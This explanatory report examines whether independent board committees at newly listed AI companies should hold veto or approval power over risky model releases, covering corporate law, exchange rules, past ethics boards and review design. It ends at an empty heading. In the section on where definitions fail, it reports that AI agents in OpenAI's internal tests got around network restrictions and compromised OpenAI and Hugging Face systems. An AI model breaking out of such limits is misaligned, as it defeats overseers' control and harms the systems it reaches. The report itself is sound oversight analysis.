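# Independent board committees with power to block high-risk AI deployments at newly public companies

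## Boards, committees and founder control at newly listed AI companies

One proposal would give the boards of publicly traded AI companies an AI risk committee with a veto. Its members would be independent directors, who have no ties to the company or its founder that would bias their judgment. They could block the release of a dangerous AI system, a misuse of data or an unlawful export, even if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

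The idea became a practical matter in 2026, when large AI developers began listing on stock exchanges. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI developer xAI in February and listed on June 12, raising $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public on October 26 and listed in November. Experts interviewed for The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) had warned in May that Musk's continued control of SpaceX could set a precedent for Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

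### What a board does and what it can delegate

Shareholders own a company but elect a board of directors to oversee it. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the rest. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law places its business under the board's direction. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and section 21.401 of the Texas Business Organizations Code gives its board the same role. A chief executive's authority comes from the board and the company's bylaws, so the board can keep the final decision on AI releases for itself, or give it to some of its members, without needing a new kind of legal power.

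Section 141(c) of the Delaware statute covers the second course. For companies formed since July 1996, a board may set up a committee of one or more directors and give it, by resolution or through the bylaws, almost any of the board's powers. The committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend steps that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers, except for electing or removing directors. Neither limit applies to releasing an AI model or signing a data contract, so a Delaware board can give a committee full authority over those decisions.

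Texas is a little stricter. Under section 21.416 of its code, a board may form committees if the company's governing documents authorize them. The list of forbidden acts is longer and includes filling board vacancies and electing or removing officers. A Texas committee could therefore refuse a release, but only the full board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored the refusal. The directors outside the committee also keep their own legal responsibilities after they delegate.

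Most large companies have several standing, or permanent, committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, the compensation committee sets executives' pay, and the nominating committee picks candidates for the board. A special committee exists for one decision. After Musk called a merger of SpaceX and his car company Tesla a "good idea", SpaceX confirmed that its board had formed a special committee to evaluate a combination, and Tesla formed its own, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. The main reason to want a standing committee for AI releases is that they recur every few months, and a board might never convene a special committee for a release that its chief executive considers routine.

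Committee members owe the company the same duties as other directors. In Delaware, the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court held that directors also breach the duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company's compliance with the law. Texas courts impose broadly similar duties. Judges in both states apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted properly if they decided in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. Since 2025, section 21.419 of the Texas code has made that presumption statutory for listed companies, and a shareholder who sues must prove something as serious as fraud or a knowing violation of law. The rule would protect directors who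 decided carefully, whether a committee blocked a lucrative release or a board approved a risky one.

Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. A committee at an ordinary corporation would therefore need to justify blocking a deployment by the company's own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping government contracts. Anthropic's directors could cite public safety as a reason in its own right, because the company is a public benefit corporation. Section 365 of the Delaware statute requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

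How much a duty constrains directors also depends on who can enforce it. Shareholders usually enforce it through a derivative suit, suing directors on the company's behalf. Section 21.552 of the Texas code lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding for bringing such a suit, of up to 3 percent of its shares. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) describes SpaceX's plan to require the full 3 percent. At SpaceX's size, that means billions of dollars of stock.

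### Dual-class shares and the controlled company

In a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others. SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, while its Class B shares, which Musk and a small group of insiders hold, have ten. At that ratio, the two classes have equal votes when there are ten Class A shares for every Class B share. A founder who held all the Class B shares could therefore outvote everyone else while owning just over 9 percent of the company.

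Corporate Board Member's *Will SpaceX Change The Fiduciary Role Of Corporate Directors?* put Musk's stake in SpaceX at 42.5 percent of the equity and 83.8 percent of the votes. Class B holders can also elect a majority of the board by themselves, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares. Anthropic instead gives a trust the right to elect most of its board.

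Voting control also affects which stock exchange rules a company must follow. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq, where Rule 5615(c) defines a controlled company as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company need not follow several of the rules on independence. Any newly listed company also has time to comply with the independence rules that apply to it.

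| Nasdaq requirement | Ordinary company | Controlled company | Time allowed after a first listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority on the board, Rule 5605(b) | Applies | Falls away | One year |
| Independent compensation committee, Rule 5605(d) | Applies | Falls away | One independent member at about the time of listing, a majority within 90 days, all within a year |
| Independent directors choose board nominees, Rule 5605(e) | Applies | Falls away | The same steps, where a committee does the choosing |
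| Independent audit committee, Rule 5605(c) | Applies | Applies | The same steps |

Even a company controlled by its founder must have an audit committee, because Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US share offerings, obliges exchanges to require one. Oxfam America's *Investor Brief SpaceX* identifies it as the only committee that must be independent at a controlled company. According to ProxyPro's *SpaceX Board Lacks Mars Colonization Experience*, it was also the only committee SpaceX had at the time of its offering. If a founder's share of the votes later falls to 50% or less, Nasdaq gives the company a year to comply with the rules it had been exempt from.

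None of these rules requires a committee on AI or safety, but the exemption for controlled companies would affect such a committee indirectly. On an ordinary board, independent nominating directors would have a say in who could sit on it, and an independent compensation committee would decide whether executives lose a bonus when a launch slips. At a controlled company the founder can influence both decisions, so an AI committee would start without that support.

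### The proposal and who has asked for something like it

The committee would be permanent, consist only of independent directors, and hold binding power over AI risk, data governance (how the company collects and uses people's data) and export compliance (following the laws on sending sensitive technology abroad). If it refused to approve something, management could not lawfully go ahead. The investors who wrote to SpaceX before its listing asked for narrower measures.

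The closest request came from public pension funds. In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the head of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, wrote to SpaceX on behalf of funds with more than $1 trillion. They asked for equal votes per share, or an end to the extra votes within seven years (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). They also wanted a majority-independent board, a chair who was not also chief executive, and independent audit, nominating and compensation committees. They objected to any rule that made Musk's removal depend on his own consent, to compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims, and to the 3 percent threshold for lawsuits. Finally, they asked that every material deal between SpaceX and Musk's other companies require approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the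 shareholders unconnected to him.

That last item is a real veto, since a deal could not go ahead without the committee's approval. But it covers conflicts of interest and leaves AI releases to management. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's filing, published a week later, contained every provision the funds had criticized.

In June the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large asset owners, sent SpaceX a longer letter. A coalition of 13 state financial officers backed it, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers Urging SpaceX* (2026). The Council repeated the call for equal votes or a seven-year limit on unequal ones. Its policies call for a board that is at least two-thirds independent, and it urged SpaceX to make its audit, nominating and compensation committees fully independent.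 Where one person is both chair and chief executive, it wants a lead independent director who approves the board's agendas and the information sent to it. Control over that information would also matter to an AI committee, because directors can't block a release they don't know about.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX stock, concentrated on disclosure. *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* (Barbarino, 2026) reported that the group warned potential buyers on June 5. According to Board Stewardship's *Activist Shareholder Group Raises Governance Concerns Over SpaceX*, the group objected to Musk's voting power, compulsory arbitration and the ownership threshold for shareholder proposals. On June 16, SOC wrote to the SEC that SpaceX had failed to disclose the departure of most of xAI's co-founders, and urged the agency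 to vet companies thoroughly as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared their own offerings.

Other critics focused more directly on AI. Former OpenAI staff and several nonprofits argued, in a letter that WIRED covered, that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. Johan Sulaeman, a finance professor who directs the Sustainable and Green Finance Institute (SGFIN) in Singapore, objected in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* (2026) that the company combined environmental shortcuts in building AI data centers with a share structure that leaves public investors little influence over them. He thinks regulators and investors should have demanded governance worthy of SpaceX's valuation before investors bought in. SGFIN concluded that the AI economy's physical footprint "must be measured, governed and priced". These objections concern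 power, water and who bears the costs more than which models a company releases.

The demand that bears most directly on releases came in October, after Anthropic's filing, from Rohan Sharma, who works on AI standards and has written a book on AI and boards. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) called on AI companies to specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, to plan for the cost of a delay, and to report any bypass promptly to the responsible board committee. He did not reserve the power to pause for independent directors, so a company could meet his first demand by giving that power to a senior officer.

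The full proposal therefore extends these demands. It applies the binding approval that the pension funds wanted for Musk's business deals to the releases that Sharma is concerned about, and also to data and exports.

### The case for founder control

Defenders of founder control point to what founders have built. Epstein wrote in *Public Company, Private Control* that SpaceX began in 2002 with an ambition many people thought unrealistic, and went on to build a fleet of reusable rockets and the Starlink satellite network. He wrote of Musk, "At this stage, it is difficult to bet against him." Shang Chou, co-founder of the investment firm Dishmi Capital, told reporters that buyers think less about valuation when they are offered "a seat on a rocket ship". Even the Council of Institutional Investors granted that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value".

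SpaceX's record of long-term bets is impressive, but it built that record as a private company, with no public shareholders until June 2026. Its history supports the claim that an unconstrained founder can pursue a distant goal for two decades. It is much weaker evidence on whether a veto over a small class of dangerous releases would have interfered with that pursuit.

The argument from speed is a more direct objection to the proposal. Sulaeman, who rejects the argument, summarized its supporters' view as being that the electricity grid is too slow, permits are too cumbersome, and AI is too strategically important to wait. A committee that can stop a release will sometimes stop a harmless one, and a competitor may ship first. How much this should count depends on how often the committee would be wrong and how harmful the releases it caught would be. A founder's supporters and critics tend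 to disagree about both.

Some investors also doubt that formal independence achieves much. Shah told Fortune (2026) in August that nobody has clear evidence that splitting the chair and chief executive roles "always leads to better performance", and he criticized a "check-list approach" that treats dual-class shares as bad and separate roles as good. Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, has long argued for independent chairs. Shah's point is a fair objection to rigid rules, but "always" is a very demanding standard, and he was talking about returns. An AI committee would exist partly to prevent harm to people who own no shares, and a company's financial performance may never reflect that harm.

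Many investors who dislike a founder's terms cannot decline to buy the shares. The New York and California funds hold much of their money in index funds, which buy whatever enters the index, so they expected to become SpaceX shareholders. Index providers then cut the usual waiting period for SpaceX from five months to two weeks, according to The Asset.

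## How a veto differs from advice and oversight

An AI committee could have only a right to be informed, or it could have the power to block a decision, as the pension funds wanted for Musk's business deals. Companies often write "oversight" in their documents without specifying how much authority that includes.

A committee can have one of four levels of authority. An advisory committee gives an opinion, and management decides. An oversight committee has a right to information and can question executives, but management still decides unless the full board steps in. If a committee has approval power, a release can't go ahead until the committee agrees. If it has a veto, the release goes ahead on schedule unless the committee blocks it.

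People often call approval power a veto, since both let a committee stop a release that the chief executive wants. But if the committee says nothing, the release can go ahead under a veto and not under approval power.

| Level of authority | The committee is silent | The chief executive objects to its view | Management goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | The release goes ahead | The chief executive's view prevails | Management has broken no rule; members can resign or go public |
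| Overseeing | The release goes ahead | The chief executive's view prevails unless the full board intervenes | Management has broken no rule; the committee can complain to the full board |
| Approving | The release waits | The release still waits | Management has exceeded its authority |
| Vetoing | The release goes ahead when the review period ends | The committee's "no" stands | Management has exceeded its authority if it ignored a "no" or did not wait for the review |

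The board could dismiss an executive who exceeds that authority, and the company could sue for its losses or ask a court to halt the release. But all of this takes time. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) people have already downloaded.

### Why approval is stricter than a veto

The voting rule can decide whether a divided committee blocks a risky release. Suppose two of five members want to go ahead, two want to stop and one can't decide. The release waits if it needs three votes in favor, but goes out if stopping it takes three votes against.

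Delay has a similar effect. Directors work part-time, and a committee may meet only once a quarter. If the company needed the committee's approval, a model ready a week after a meeting would wait almost three months, unless the committee called a special meeting. Under a veto with a ten-day review period, customers would be using the model long before the directors next met.

Voting rules therefore matter. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warned in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if it needs too large a majority or too high a quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part), which biases it toward inaction. They added that a board that can meet only when the company asks would respond badly to emergencies. Inaction is cautious when a release needs the committee's approval, though it may cost the company money, but when the committee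 has only a veto, inaction lets through the kind of release it exists to stop.

The two powers also give executives different reasons to share information. Executives who need a "yes" will want to send test results early and answer the directors' questions. If they only need to avoid a "no" before a deadline, they have some reason to send the results late or bury the worrying ones in a long document. Schuett and colleagues list both as ways a company could distort what an ethics board sees. A veto can guard against this if the review period starts only once the committee has received everything on an agreed list.

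The main argument for a veto over required approval is that most releases are harmless. AI companies ship small updates constantly, and directors who had to approve each one would either delay the business or start approving without reading. Required approval therefore seems better for the few releases that meet a risk test set in advance, with a veto or plain oversight for the rest. Using a veto for everything would save time, but the company's most dangerous releases would go ahead unless the committee blocked them.

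### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Two well-known AI ethics bodies had only the power to advise, and both ended badly, though for different reasons.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members, including a behavioral economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat. The council was to meet four times that year on questions such as facial recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The council's job was to provide recommendations, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), and it had no power over any product.

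Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, to be removed from the council over what they described as her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met.

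That dispute shows how easily a company can end a body that exists only at the company's discretion, since Google didn't need anyone else's consent. The dispute was about who sat on the council, so it doesn't show whether Google would have followed the council's advice.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that lasted about three years and had some influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members credited the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data. They acknowledged that their role was "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before.

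In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8-4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. Members knew that Axon might run the trial anyway, so they also set out the controls it would need. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with surveillance cameras. The members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and they said it had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

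Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned on June 6, according to Barrett (2022) in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. Axon halted the plan, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called it "unfortunate" that some members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Later that year, Axon announced a new advisory council, which comments on a limited number of products.

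Axon's board got its way, at least for a time, but most of its members had to resign to do so. Mass resignation can be effective because it is public and embarrassing, but the same people can't resign again over the next product. If the board had held approval power or a veto, its 8-4 vote would have been enough to stop the trial. That power probably wouldn't have prevented the June announcement, because a company can announce a plan without deploying anything. To intervene that early, a committee would need power over development or public commitments as well as releases.

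### Making an ethics board's decisions binding

Schuett and colleagues set out the choices an AI company faces when designing an ethics board, partly in response to the failures at Google and Axon. They organized these choices into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and what resources it has. The board could advise the directors, oversee model releases, help with risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret the company's ethical principles and hear from whistleblowers. A board that helped with risk assessments might also have the power to veto or delay a deployment.

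Whether a board's decisions can bind the company depends mostly on the board's legal form. An external board is a separate organization, and the company can agree by contract to follow its decisions. If the company ignores one anyway, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. An internal board consists of employees, and senior management can disband it. Making its decisions legally binding would be "very difficult, if not impossible".

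A binding decision can still be overridden. One option in the paper is to let the company's directors overrule the ethics board by the same majority. For example, if two-thirds of the ethics board voted to block a release, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to lift the block.

Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding power in practice, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. It had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta supplied through a trust several years in advance so that the company couldn't use money as leverage. But most of the board's cases concern particular posts, and losing a case costs Meta far less than a delay to a major AI model would cost its developer.

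Boards without binding power can publish their decisions or threaten to resign, and employees and shareholders can add pressure. The paper argues that binding boards would probably be more effective, but that many companies would refuse to create them because it would mean giving up power. Both claims are plausible, but they rest more on reasoning than on evidence because there was only one binding board to study.

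A committee of directors avoids much of the legal difficulty. The ethics boards in the paper sit outside the board of directors, so they need a contract to bind the company. A board committee uses power that the directors already hold and can delegate under Delaware and Texas law, so its refusal can bind management without a contract.

### What the law requires

Delaware's oversight duty, California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice all affect how AI companies govern themselves, but none requires a committee with a veto.

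The Delaware duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery, and *Stone v. Ritter* later confirmed the duty. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019), directors can breach it either by completely failing to set up a system for reporting the company's most important legal and business risks to the board, or by setting one up and then failing to monitor it. Shareholders rarely win such cases. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

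The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. A 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers, killed three people and led the company to recall all of its products (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject, and never received warnings known to management. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of the case, holding that directors must at least try to set up a system for monitoring their company's central risks. It did not decide whether Blue Bell's directors had breached their duty.

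Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so *Marchand* gives the directors of a Delaware company such as Anthropic a good reason to have a committee that monitors it. But the directors' duty is mostly to stay informed. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* lists questions that courts ask about oversight, including whether a committee is specifically responsible for the most important operations, whether management must report to the board on a regular schedule, and whether warning signs reach the directors. A board could do well on every question without giving the committee any power to stop a release.

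The duty also covers only certain kinds of risk. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable under *Caremark* for failing to foresee losses from subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. A dangerous AI release that broke no law might fall outside the duty for the same reason.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.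 Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and which internal governance practices ensure that it carries out these processes. The law lets each company choose who makes that decision. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "a foundational but limited regulatory regime".

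SB 53 could still strengthen a veto that a company adopted voluntarily. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework gave a committee the power to block releases, an executive who ignored the committee would put the company in breach of state law as well as its own rules. However, the company could rewrite the framework to remove that power. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

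The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers company structure in more detail. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Those that sign must assign responsibility for serious risks at five levels, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. One is oversight by the supervisory part of the company's governing body, or by another independent body such as a council.

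The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines the supervisory function as "overseeing and monitoring executive decision-making". A committee of independent directors would fit that definition even without a veto. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must keep track of their key risk decisions and provide this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could then learn whether executives had ignored a committee's warning, though perhaps only after the release.

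### How many companies have an AI committee, and what it can do

Large companies have begun to assign oversight of AI to board committees, but most smaller ones don't report any board oversight of it. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) reviewed 3,048 US companies and found that 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) found that 54% of S&P 100 companies did so in 2025. Of those, 63% assigned the job to a particular committee, or about a third of the whole index. These figures count only what companies disclose, so some boards may discuss AI without saying so.

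*Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reports that around 40% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed in 2025 that a board committee was responsible for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. This was usually the audit committee, although other committees were more likely to have the responsibility written into their charters. Separate technology committees are less common. According to *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018.

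Very little of this involves a power to stop anything. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) describes the committees' work as reviewing AI strategy, deployment and risks. Wenger's examples are also forms of oversight. Citigroup's technology committee "reviews" trends and receives information from management, a Lockheed Martin committee "regularly assesses" AI in classified programs, and Meta's privacy committee is responsible for "overseeing" AI development. In surveys by Wenger's firm, the investor adviser Glass Lewis, 49% of US investors wanted companies to assign responsibility for AI in a committee charter or similar document. That would clarify who oversees AI, but a charter that provides only for "review" gives the committee no extra authority.

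*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published policies of 12 AI developers and found substantial oversight by the board or a risk committee at only three. The South Korean company Naver gave final decisions to its board or risk management committee, which amounts to approval. OpenAI's policy let a safety committee review decisions and said the board "may reverse a decision", which is closer to a veto. Anthropic's board approved the company's safety policy and received reports on individual models. At most of the 12, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to release a model.

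### Whether a veto blurs responsibility

Critics worry that a veto would leave nobody clearly responsible. If a release that the committee had not blocked caused harm, the chief executive could blame the committee, and the directors could say they had relied on the engineers. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect an ethics board to catch problems, which is especially bad if the board can do only a quick check. Schuett and colleagues suggest that clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce this risk.

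Companies already deal with a similar problem in financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to independent audit committees at listed US companies and requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the accounts personally. The committee's review doesn't excuse a false certification. An AI company could divide the work in the same way, with a named executive signing the risk assessment and answering for its accuracy, and the committee answering for the judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable.

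The committee would then need a way to check what the executive had signed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points to internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board's audit committee so that the business they are checking can't put pressure on them. Similar staff could test a safety report before the AI committee voted on it.

The worry about responsibility applies more to a veto than to approval. Approval requires a vote, which records each director's decision. When a release goes ahead because ten days have passed without a veto, no director has had to decide anything, and any of them can later say they never looked closely. A company that preferred a veto could reduce the problem by requiring each director who does not object to record that decision and the reasons for it.

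Responsibility is also unclear when a committee has no power. Directors who only hear about releases can say the decision belonged to management, and shareholders would have to prove bad faith to hold them liable under *Caremark*. Directors who had the safety reports and the power to act on them would find that defense harder to make. This would give them a strong reason to read the reports, though it might also deter some good candidates from serving.

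## Which AI deployments a committee can stop, and how a review works

If only releases that meet a risk test need the committee's approval, the wording of that test determines how many releases the directors review. Lawmakers and AI companies have defined high risk by what a system is for, what it can do, or how large or new it is.

### Three definitions of high risk

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. An amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A committee could adopt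 the categories before those dates. They suit a company that sells a hiring tool better than one that sells a general-purpose model, which customers can use for many purposes its developer never listed.

Most large developers' safety frameworks are based on capability instead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model that reaches this level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the next level, "Critical", needs them during development too. This approach addresses the danger directly, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and experts may disagree about the results. According to Sharma's account of Anthropic's share filing, the company's staff analyze each model for skills that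 could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case. That is more flexible than a fixed threshold, but it gives directors no clear standard to hold management to.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold by scale, at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, so it is usually clear which models qualify. Novelty is harder to define, but a company could require a review for its first model that makes payments or controls a robot. Neither size nor novelty is dangerous in itself, so these tests cover some harmless models and miss some small, dangerous ones.

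### Where the definitions fail

Models can do harm before anyone releases them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. A definition based on the uses listed in the AI Act would not have covered this incident, because the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. A capability threshold helps only if the company tests a model before its own staff start using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

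*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that AI companies create an internal team to supervise AI use by their own staff, and an independent board to make the final decisions based on the team's report. A committee of directors could fill that board's role if its charter defines "deployment" to include internal use.

A small update can give a product a dangerous skill without changing its purpose or needing much computing. Only a capability test would detect the skill, and only if the company repeats the test for updates. The update may change only the software that an AI agent combines with its model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Testing a complete agent is still expensive, which gives companies a reason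 to test only the model.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. Publishing the weights also lets users remove the safeguards, so a capability test should measure what the model can do without them.

| Hard case | Definition by use | Definition by capability | Definition by scale or novelty |
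|---|---|---|---|
| A model for internal use only | Usually leaves it out | Includes it if testing comes before internal use | Includes it if the model is large enough |
| A small update that adds a dangerous skill | Leaves it out | Includes it if the company tests updates | Usually leaves it out |
| A release of weights | Depends on uses nobody can foresee | Includes it if the company tests without safeguards | Includes it if the model is large or the company has never released weights |

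Capability is the best main test, but it shouldn't be the only one. A charter could also require approval for any release of weights from the company's most capable models, and for internal use of any model above a set size. The committee would then have to review some harmless cases, but these decisions are rare enough for directors to handle.

If management decides whether a model meets the test, an executive can keep a release away from the committee by judging that it falls just short. The committee therefore needs the right to call in any release for review, and it needs a regular list of the releases management decided not to send.

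### A review from trigger to restart

A review starts when a named executive reports that a model has met the test, or when the committee decides on its own to review a model. Employees could also be allowed to start one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about a single national project to build highly capable AI, recommends letting any worried member of staff trigger an initial halt and requiring more senior approval the longer the pause lasts. A company could adapt this by requiring the committee's chair to approve any pause of more than a few days.

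Management then compiles an evidence file, which should include test results with and without safeguards, past incidents, the plan for monitoring misuse, and staff objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to cover earlier choices too, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor, because a release may be only the last of hundreds of decisions. They also want someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release to challenge the decision before the company acts on it.

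The file should include outside test results, but evaluators should send them straight to the directors so that management can't edit them first. An outside review can lead a company to revise its own analysis. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research. It published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

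Directors who aren't engineers can still ask useful questions, such as what test result would have made the team recommend against release, which staff disagree, and how quickly the company could detect misuse and switch the model off. If nobody can name a result that would have changed the recommendation, the tests probably weren't a real check on the release.

The committee can then approve the release, approve it with limits, delay it until the company has done specified work, or refuse it. Limits might restrict the model to vetted customers or switch off a risky function. Approval with limits will often be attractive because the company can earn some money while it fixes the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible decisions and a larger majority for decisions that may be irreversible. On a five-member committee,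 a release on the company's own servers might need three votes in favor, and a release of the model's weights might need four.

The committee should write down its reasons before the release goes ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person rather than a committee to own each decision, because responsibility tends to disappear in a group. A vote by five directors is hard to reconcile with that, but recording how each director voted, and why, would come close. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also publish a summary of who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened, but keep the challengers' names confidential.

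Recording candid reasons carries some legal risk. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain board records, and a plaintiff could later quote a director's doubts. But the business judgment rule protects directors who informed themselves, so a careful record will usually help them more than a sparse one.

If the committee delays or refuses a release, it needs to set conditions for approving it later. Otherwise management won't know what to fix, and may keep asking until the directors give in. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, before training could resume, technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by clear evidence, that going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk. An AI committee could also have evaluators repeat the failed test using new attacks, in case the company had only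 blocked the old ones.

### Staff, advisers and a budget

Most of what directors read comes from management. When OpenAI made its safety committee independent in 2024, it said that company leaders would brief members on the safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee would have regular contact with safety and security staff (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Contact with staff is probably more useful than the briefings, because executives who want a release decide what goes into a briefing.

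Staff won't speak freely if they could lose their jobs for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker can pull without punishment to stop the production line. An AI committee could offer similar protection by meeting safety staff without executives present and by requiring the company to get its consent before dismissing the head of safety.

The committee needs its own experts too. Rule 10A-3 lets audit committees hire independent advisers and requires the company to pay for them. No equivalent rule covers AI committees, so a board would have to put the same rights in the committee charter. A few technical staff who reported to the committee could read test logs that the directors don't have time to read, and would cost a large developer very little.

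### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

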